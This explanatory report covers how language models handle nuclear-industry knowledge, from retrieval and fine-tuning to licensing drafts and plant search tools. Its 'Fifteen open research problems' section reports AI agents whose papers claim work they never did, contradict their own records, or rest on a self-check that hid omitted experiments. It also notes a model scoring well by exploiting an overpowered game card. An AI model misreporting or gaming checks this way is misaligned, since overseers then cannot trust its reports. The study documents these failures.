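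### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning helped Gemma more than retrieval did, but the two together added less than the sum of their separate gains. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned much of the handbooks' content from the practice questions.

Fine-tuning is less suitable for teaching a model new facts. The AliceAI report cites earlier research showing that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, and that intensive training on new facts can make them invent more false information. Fine-tuning probably works best for teaching the vocabulary and methods of a field, where the model already has most of the background.

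A specialised subject may also have too little text to train a model on. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Industry* (2025) describes using a language model to write questions and answers about CANDU reactors, a Canadian design cooled by heavy water. One question is what happens to reactor power if a control rod fails to insert fully. This method turns a few documents into many examples, so each fact appears more often. But the new examples can't add plant knowledge missing from both the documents and the model, and any mistakes in them become part of the training data.

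### Matching the method to the question

The question types that Yuchi and colleagues use for scoring don't help much in working out how to close a gap in a model's knowledge, because a numeric answer could be a physical constant, the result of a calculation or a setting at one plant.

| Question | Most suitable method | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What slows the neutrons in a pressurised water reactor? | None needed with a current model | Very little |
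| What did an old laboratory report measure for a rare alloy? | Retrieval, or a much larger model | The search misses the report |
| How much heat does this spent fuel assembly give off? | Reasoning with a calculation program | The records of the fuel's use are wrong |
| How long may this diesel generator be out of service? | Retrieval | The file is out of date, or the model misses an exception |
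| How should an engineer set out this type of safety calculation? | Fine-tuning on good examples | The required method changes |
| Is this pump's vibration normal for this plant? | Retrieval, if someone has recorded the history | Nobody wrote it down |

A larger model is the right solution less often than people who call these gaps temporary suggest. For most of these questions, someone at the utility has to supply a document, a program or a set of examples.

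### Knowledge that developers cannot get

Language models such as GPT-4 passed medical and legal examinations early and without special training. Hwang and colleagues give a good reason not to expect the same in reactor operation. Medicine and law make up a large part of the public web, while knowledge of how to run a reactor is mostly in regulatory filings, vendor manuals and utility procedures. Many of these documents are proprietary, and search engines index others poorly.

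A larger model will not know what is in a manual that its developer never had. The manual's owner can make it available to a model through retrieval, and many utilities would have to do this on their own machines. Hwang and colleagues add that regulators need to inspect the model, its training material and its document index together, which rules out closed frontier models. This part of the gap will therefore close one utility at a time, at a pace that depends on contracts and IT projects. Better open-weight models would still help by making better use of the same documents.

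The law restricts other information. In the United States, for example, plants may not publish their detailed security plans, and companies need government authorisation to share some reactor technology with other countries. A public model should not close this gap. A utility could let a model on its own secure system use some of the material, but only to help staff who are allowed to see it.

Tacit knowledge is even harder for models to acquire. An experienced operator may know that one valve sticks in cold weather, or that a certain alarm usually means a faulty sensor. Interviews with retiring staff and careful maintenance notes can capture some of this knowledge, and retrieval can then make it available to a model. But people can't always explain what they notice, so some of it is never written down, and training a model on ten times as much text will not supply it.

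### Learning from experience

A new engineer picks up tacit knowledge by doing the job. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models can learn in a similar way. The researchers chose Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness adventure game played mostly with cards, because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game. Models play repeatedly and can take notes, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In July 2026, frontier models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert humans.

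By October the scores were very different. Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers have since banned. Finding the card took some skill, but doing so does not show that the model got better with practice, which is what the test is meant to measure.

The July result comes from only one game, and a newer model could quickly overturn it. Until then, it is a reason to doubt claims that a tool will learn about a plant simply by being used there. RADIANT-LLM records the simulation errors it has resolved, and Ndum says that it becomes more intelligent with use. A laboratory could check this claim by giving the same new problems to two copies, one with six months of notes and one with none.

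### Knowledge that developers remove

Sometimes a model lacks knowledge because its developer removed it from the training material. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new model kept most of its improvement, perhaps because hacking ability comes largely from general skill with software.

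Removal may work better for facts that a model can't deduce. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. The models lacked the knowledge, and it was hard to restore by fine-tuning. Their unrelated abilities did not measurably decline. They could still use the information when the researchers supplied it with the question.

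A developer that filters out material about nuclear weapons could accidentally remove some material about civil nuclear energy, since both use much of the same vocabulary. No published result shows how often this happens. If it does happen, one company's models could continue to know little about civil nuclear energy while another's improve.

### Whether a model needs to remember

Engineers look up the operating limits they haven't memorised and think about how those limits apply. If a model can do the same, its poor memory for rare facts may hardly matter, and better reasoning could close much of the gap without any new nuclear training text.

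The evidence supports this for questions that one passage can answer. Models in the radiology study did much better when the search found the right text, and even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the information they were given. Reliability is difficult because both the search and the model must succeed. If the search finds the right clause 95% of the time and the model then applies it correctly 95% of the time, about 90% of answers are correct. Getting 99% of answers right requires a success rate of about 99.5% at each step.

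The argument for relying on search is weaker when the model has to know what to look for. Suppose an engineer asks whether a pump seal made of PTFE (Teflon) would suit a pipe near the reactor. PTFE resists heat and most chemicals, so a model could check the temperature and water chemistry and approve the seal. But radiation damages PTFE at fairly low doses. A model that doesn't remember this has no reason to search for radiation limits, which the engineer's question doesn't mention. The AliceAI developers rely on search for rare and recent facts, but they want broad knowledge in the model itself because complex requests often combine several facts.

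A utility could find out why a model fails by asking it a few hundred questions about the utility's plant in three ways: with no documents, with the whole document library, and with only the relevant pages. If the model fails even with the relevant pages, its reading or reasoning is too weak, and a better general model will probably help. If it succeeds with those pages but fails with the library, the utility needs a better search system. If it does well with the library, it doesn't need to remember the answers to these questions.

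## From correct answers to useful technical work

A model that correctly answers every question about a plant's documents could still do poor engineering work. An engineer also has to decide which questions matter, notice when a result makes no physical sense, and produce work that colleagues can check. Few studies measure these abilities, and many reports about the use of models in nuclear work come from the companies and agencies that promote the models.

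### A day at Oak Ridge

On May 1, 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee gave 14 teams of researchers one day to try language models on problems from their own fields. Six teams worked on fusion and eight on fission. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes the teams' results with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models.

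A four-person team used ChatGPT-4.5 to plan an AI system that could simulate and control a fusion reactor. They gave the model their notes and a list of their specialities, and it divided the project into tasks for each of them. Within a few hours they had a coherent concept paper. The paper did not cover implementation, which would start with tens of thousands of hours of supercomputer time.

Another team used a language model to write a program that estimates, from sound and strain measurements, how far a material has degraded. The program's estimates accounted for at least 90% of the variation. The model wrote the program in Mathematica but had trouble with Python, and the results still needed extensive validation.

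A third team asked how to carry heat away from a fusion plasma. The model gave the correct equation for heat transfer, then suggested pumping the coolant at 50,000 metres a second, more than four times the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity. Any engineer would catch that error. The model also invented citations in a paper it drafted to help the team seek funding, and those would have been easier to miss.

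The team whose task was closest to everyday plant work studied how to raise the output of an existing pressurised water reactor. The model outlined a sensible way to link simulations of the neutrons, cooling water, fuel and structure, but it could not write working input files for the export-controlled simulation programs. Other teams had the same trouble with restricted programs, and no team had code ready for real use by the end of the day.

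The workshop does not show how much time the models saved, because no team worked without them and the teams judged their own results. The models are also 19 months old. Current ones write much better Python and would probably invent fewer citations, but they still can't read papers behind a paywall or manuals that their developers never had.

### Fifteen open research problems

A more demanding test came out in October 2026. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists what follow-up they would like to see to their own published or recent work. Nearly all of them had ties to US national laboratories. One wanted to know where a theory of laser-heated plasma stops matching simulations, and another how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate. None of the 15 problems they proposed had a known answer.

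The researchers gave each problem to nine AI agents, models set up to run programs and work through many steps on their own. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions its follow-up paper had to meet. It could search the web and had no time limit. A submission counted as valid if it was honest, included everything the task required, and met the scientist's conditions for success.

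None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. The table shows the results for the six agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column gives the share of items passed on the scientists' checklists, which covered the required files and the scientific conditions.

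| Agent | Passed the honesty check (of 15) | Numbers contradicted the records (of 15) | Checklist items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 84% |

The three open-weight agents did worse, passing between 44% and 53% of the checklist items and never passing the honesty check.

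The score of zero makes the best agents look worse than they are, because a submission had to pass every item. An agent with an 84% chance of passing each of 30 independent items would pass all of them about once in 200 attempts. To pass half the time, it would need about 97.7% per item. Many submissions also failed on record-keeping. In 128 submissions, the required files were inadequate, missing items such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Only 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, although the results in some of the others can't be trusted.

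It is also unclear how well people would have done, since nobody had attempted these problems before. GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. The scientists who set the problems checked some of this grading by reading papers without knowing which agent had written them. Their 41 judgements on whether a paper had met its goal all matched the automatic grading. However, those papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check does not show whether GPT-6 Astra graded itself fairly.

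Even with these reservations, the results contrast sharply with test scores. GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, but it did not produce one valid paper in 15 attempts. A mathematics problem states what to find, whereas about half of the scientists' problems required the agent to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to confirm that it had finished all its experiments. The program used the list in the agent's schedule, which left out four experiments from the original plan, and reported that 41 out of 41 were complete. American quality rules for nuclear plants require someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design, partly because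 people who check their own work tend to repeat their oversights.

Honesty seems to be improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 reported numbers that contradicted its records in 14 of 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in five. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check almost twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a few months earlier. With 15 papers each, that difference could be partly luck. Progress on the science is harder to see. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written research, describes two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress. The scientists whose unpublished work the agents were trying to match rejected both of the agents' papers.

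### A licensing chapter in a day

Models do better when people have already settled what the work should contain. In the United States, a company can build a demonstration reactor with the Energy Department's authorisation, but it needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to deploy the design commercially. The two bodies require much of the same safety information in different documents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports a trial in which Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, converted one kind of document into the other. Gordian produced 208 pages in a day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks.

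The result was only one chapter of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls it a licence application. The chapter described a generic gas-cooled reactor. Gordian drew on public regulations and NRC records, and on safety documents that specialists had already written. Experts also wrote detailed instructions for each stage. These specified what each section had to contain and how the tool should check its output, and required it to cite its sources. The one-day figure covers generating the document but not the experts' preparation.

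One expert, whom the department does not name, then reviewed the chapter for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reports that the expert found quality, rigour and depth. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert considered the chapter consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The tool had also flagged gaps in the source documents, which is useful because an applicant would otherwise discover them later.

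It was weakest at telling safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor normally runs with its coolant at up to 700°C and must never exceed 760°C. A document that gives 760°C as the top of the normal range has both numbers right but removes the safety margin. A reviewer who only compared the numbers with the source would miss the error.

The department did not publish how many errors there were or how long the review took. At ten minutes a page, reading 208 pages would take about 35 hours. Even with that review, the work would take much less time than a team working for a month or more. It is less clear how much sooner a reactor would get its licence. The NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing the application for NuScale's small reactor, and faster drafting by the applicant does not reduce those hours unless the drafts are also easier to review.

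The department also cites a study suggesting that AI could cut both drafting and review times by as much as 50%. The figure appears in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory paper that proposes a test and has no results. It is the paper's estimate of what a whole digital system linking design data to safety documents could save, so it should not count as evidence from the trial.

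The proposed test would be much more informative than the trial. A Microsoft tool would write the safety analysis for a reactor test facility in Idaho that already has an approved one. Specialists who had no part in the approved version would compare the two. The researchers would also have the tool write sections again to see whether the content stayed the same, and ask it about matters the source documents do not cover. Finally, Energy Department staff would review a version in a different format as if it were a real submission.

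### Whether writing the document is part of the safety work

Some specialists object to such tools however well they perform. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that licensing exists so that people reason about a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between designs, and explain why the plant is safe. In their view, a tool that produces licensing documents faster cannot achieve any of this. The AI Now Institute wants a ban on AI in nuclear permitting.

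An engineer describing what happens when a cooling pump fails might trace the backup pump's power supply and discover that both pumps depend on the same switchboard. The designers would then change the layout. A model that wrote a fluent description from the existing documents might miss the fault, and no one would have a reason to look for it.

The industry and its supporters usually reply that people remain in charge. The Energy Department says that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate, and its officials want specialists to spend less time drafting and more time reviewing. An NRC technology official quoted by FedScoop likewise says experts check the outputs throughout. Trey Lauderdale, who runs the nuclear AI company Atomic Canyon, argues from necessity. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), he says he sees no way for the industry to meet its expansion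 goals unless generative AI extends what its workforce can do.

The objection has little force against the Everstar trial, because specialists had already done the safety analysis and the tool reorganised it. It is much stronger for a new design, where the analysis and the writing happen together. Guerra and Khlaaf overstate their case when they warn that even the smallest licensing mistake can have catastrophic consequences. This could happen, but plants have several independent barriers to keep a single mistake from causing an accident, and documents written by people contain mistakes too.

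Their point about understanding applies even to a model that makes no mistakes. If people learn more about a plant by writing its safety analysis than by reviewing one, staff who only review the model's analysis would know less than if they had written it themselves. Someone could test this by having one group of engineers write an analysis and another review a model's version, then asking both how the plant would respond to an unfamiliar fault. If the writers did much better, a more accurate model would not solve the problem.

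Better models could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose a model writes a 208-page draft with a serious mistake every ten pages, or about 21 in total, and the reviewer finds 90% of them, leaving about two. A model ten times as accurate would make only about two mistakes, but a reviewer who has come to expect clean drafts might find only half of them, leaving one. The final document would then have about half as many mistakes as before, even though the draft had only a tenth as many.

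### What American plants use

Operating plants mostly use language models to find and draft documents. According to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors were able to adopt AI in 2026, and most had started using it. Staff search large archives, prepare reports for regulators and look up past solutions to similar problems. Nuclearn, one of the suppliers, says it works with more than 65 American companies.

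The most widely available tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 with three industry organisations. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes its two parts. One answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events by meaning, so an engineer searching for reports of a leaking pump seal can also find those that use other words. A third part, for troubleshooting, is in development.

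Plants also produce many condition reports, in which staff record defects and anything else that looks wrong. Someone has to sort these by urgency and send them to the right department. Idaho National Laboratory has a small language model called MIRACLE, whose full name refers to reviewing and analysing such reports. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* that researchers have adapted it to find and summarise documents in the NRC's public library.

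Better searching could save a modest amount of staff time. A manager at Diablo Canyon, the Californian plant that first installed Atomic Canyon's software, told The Markup (2025) that staff probably spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases. That is the working time of seven or eight people at a plant that employs more than a thousand. The larger benefit may come from what people find. An engineer who learns in a minute that another plant had the same fault could avoid a mistake far more expensive than the search.

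The coverage of NIVA's launch gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. "Fleetwide availability" means that plants belonging to the industry organisations can use the tool, not that they rely on it.

Plants do not let language models decide how to operate a reactor. Lauderdale expects these decisions to require people for the foreseeable future because the stakes are high and regulation is strict. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a more ambitious view, presented in a December 2025 talk in Vienna by Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors. One of his slides described future plants with less than 5% human intervention in normal operation. The figure is hard to interpret because a reactor running at steady power already needs few manual adjustments. Khlaaf saw it as part of a move away from human control, and Guerra, who was in the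 audience, worried that staff would lose the know-how to step in when needed.

### Ability, reliability and authority

The obstacles in these cases have three causes. A model lacks ability if it fails at a task however often it tries. It lacks reliability if it sometimes succeeds but nobody can count on it, or if it reports success when it has failed. An able and reliable model may still lack legal authority, or access to a document, a computer program or the equipment itself.

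| Obstacle | Main cause | What a better model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting coolant at 50,000 metres a second | Ability | The mistake should disappear |
| Claiming experiments that never took place | Reliability | Already much rarer in the newest models |
| Confusing a safety limit with an operating range | Ability or reliability | Fewer mistakes, but a specialist still has to check |
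| No working input for export-controlled programs | Access | Little, until someone supplies the manuals and examples |
| Deciding whether a reactor may restart | Authority | Nothing directly |
| Fitting a spare part that is slightly too large | Physical access | Better advice, but a person still does the work |

An engineer can find out whether a problem is one of ability or reliability by giving the model the same task ten times. If it never succeeds, the engineer needs a better model, better documents or a different tool. If it succeeds seven times, the model's usefulness depends on whether someone can easily recognise the three failures.

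How useful a language model is for technical work depends on the task. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get you "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that the expert remains responsible for the result. But an expert who doesn't know which parts are wrong has to check all of it. Checking a calculation is quick if a trusted program can repeat it, but checking a long argument about why a design is safe is slow.

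One way to reduce errors is to limit what the language model does. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, is leading a project in which a language model will link established simulation programs, pass data between them and catch common errors. The programs still calculate how heat moves through the fuel. Her group also tests its AI tools on calculations that students have already done. A utility could use this approach today, without waiting for an error-free model.

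Model progress improves ability directly and reliability to some extent, but it helps least with physical work. In the 2025 randomised laboratory trial, access to language models did not measurably help novices. Newer models may give beginners better instructions, but people still have to carry them out, and much of an experienced technician's tacit knowledge is about how to do that.

Technical progress affects legal authority only indirectly. A regulator is more likely to approve a tool with a long record of correct answers, but someone first has to collect that record and decide how good it must be. Regulators have started to work on this. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project that worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

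### The pace of organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change, more than model capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects. They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that may not be enough. If drafting accounts for a quarter of the time it takes to license a reactor, a tool that drafts instantly shortens licensing by a quarter, and a better drafting tool does not shorten it further.

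The nuclear industry provides some good evidence for their view. In March 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's plan for testing Microsoft's tool still named GPT-4o as an example of the models it would use. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, and OpenAI had since released models that scored more than 20 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. The plan allows for other models, but the example suggests that a careful organisation can fall far behind the latest ones.

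Part of the delay comes from evaluation. Boring and colleagues propose a framework with 24 kinds of check, from the training data to monitoring after a tool is in use. Half of them involve human reviewers. Low-risk tools and minor updates would need only some of the checks, and the framework does not specify a passing score. NIVA's pilot lasted six months. If developers release a better model every two or three months, a plant that takes six months to evaluate a model will be two or three releases behind when it starts using it.

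But the industry has moved quickly on document search. Diablo Canyon announced its installation of a search tool in November 2024, and 21 months later a similar tool was available to plants across the country. These tools were easy to adopt because engineers can check the answers against the source, and the tools have no control over the reactor. Demand also helped, since companies want to build and restart reactors while many experienced staff are leaving. The same pressures could speed up the adoption of drafting tools, though people may not check the results as carefully.

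Organisations can also shorten the wait without lowering their standards. A utility that keeps its own test questions and checked calculations could run a new model on them within days. Its engineers would still have to judge the model's longer reports, and the regulator would still have to permit any use that affects safety.
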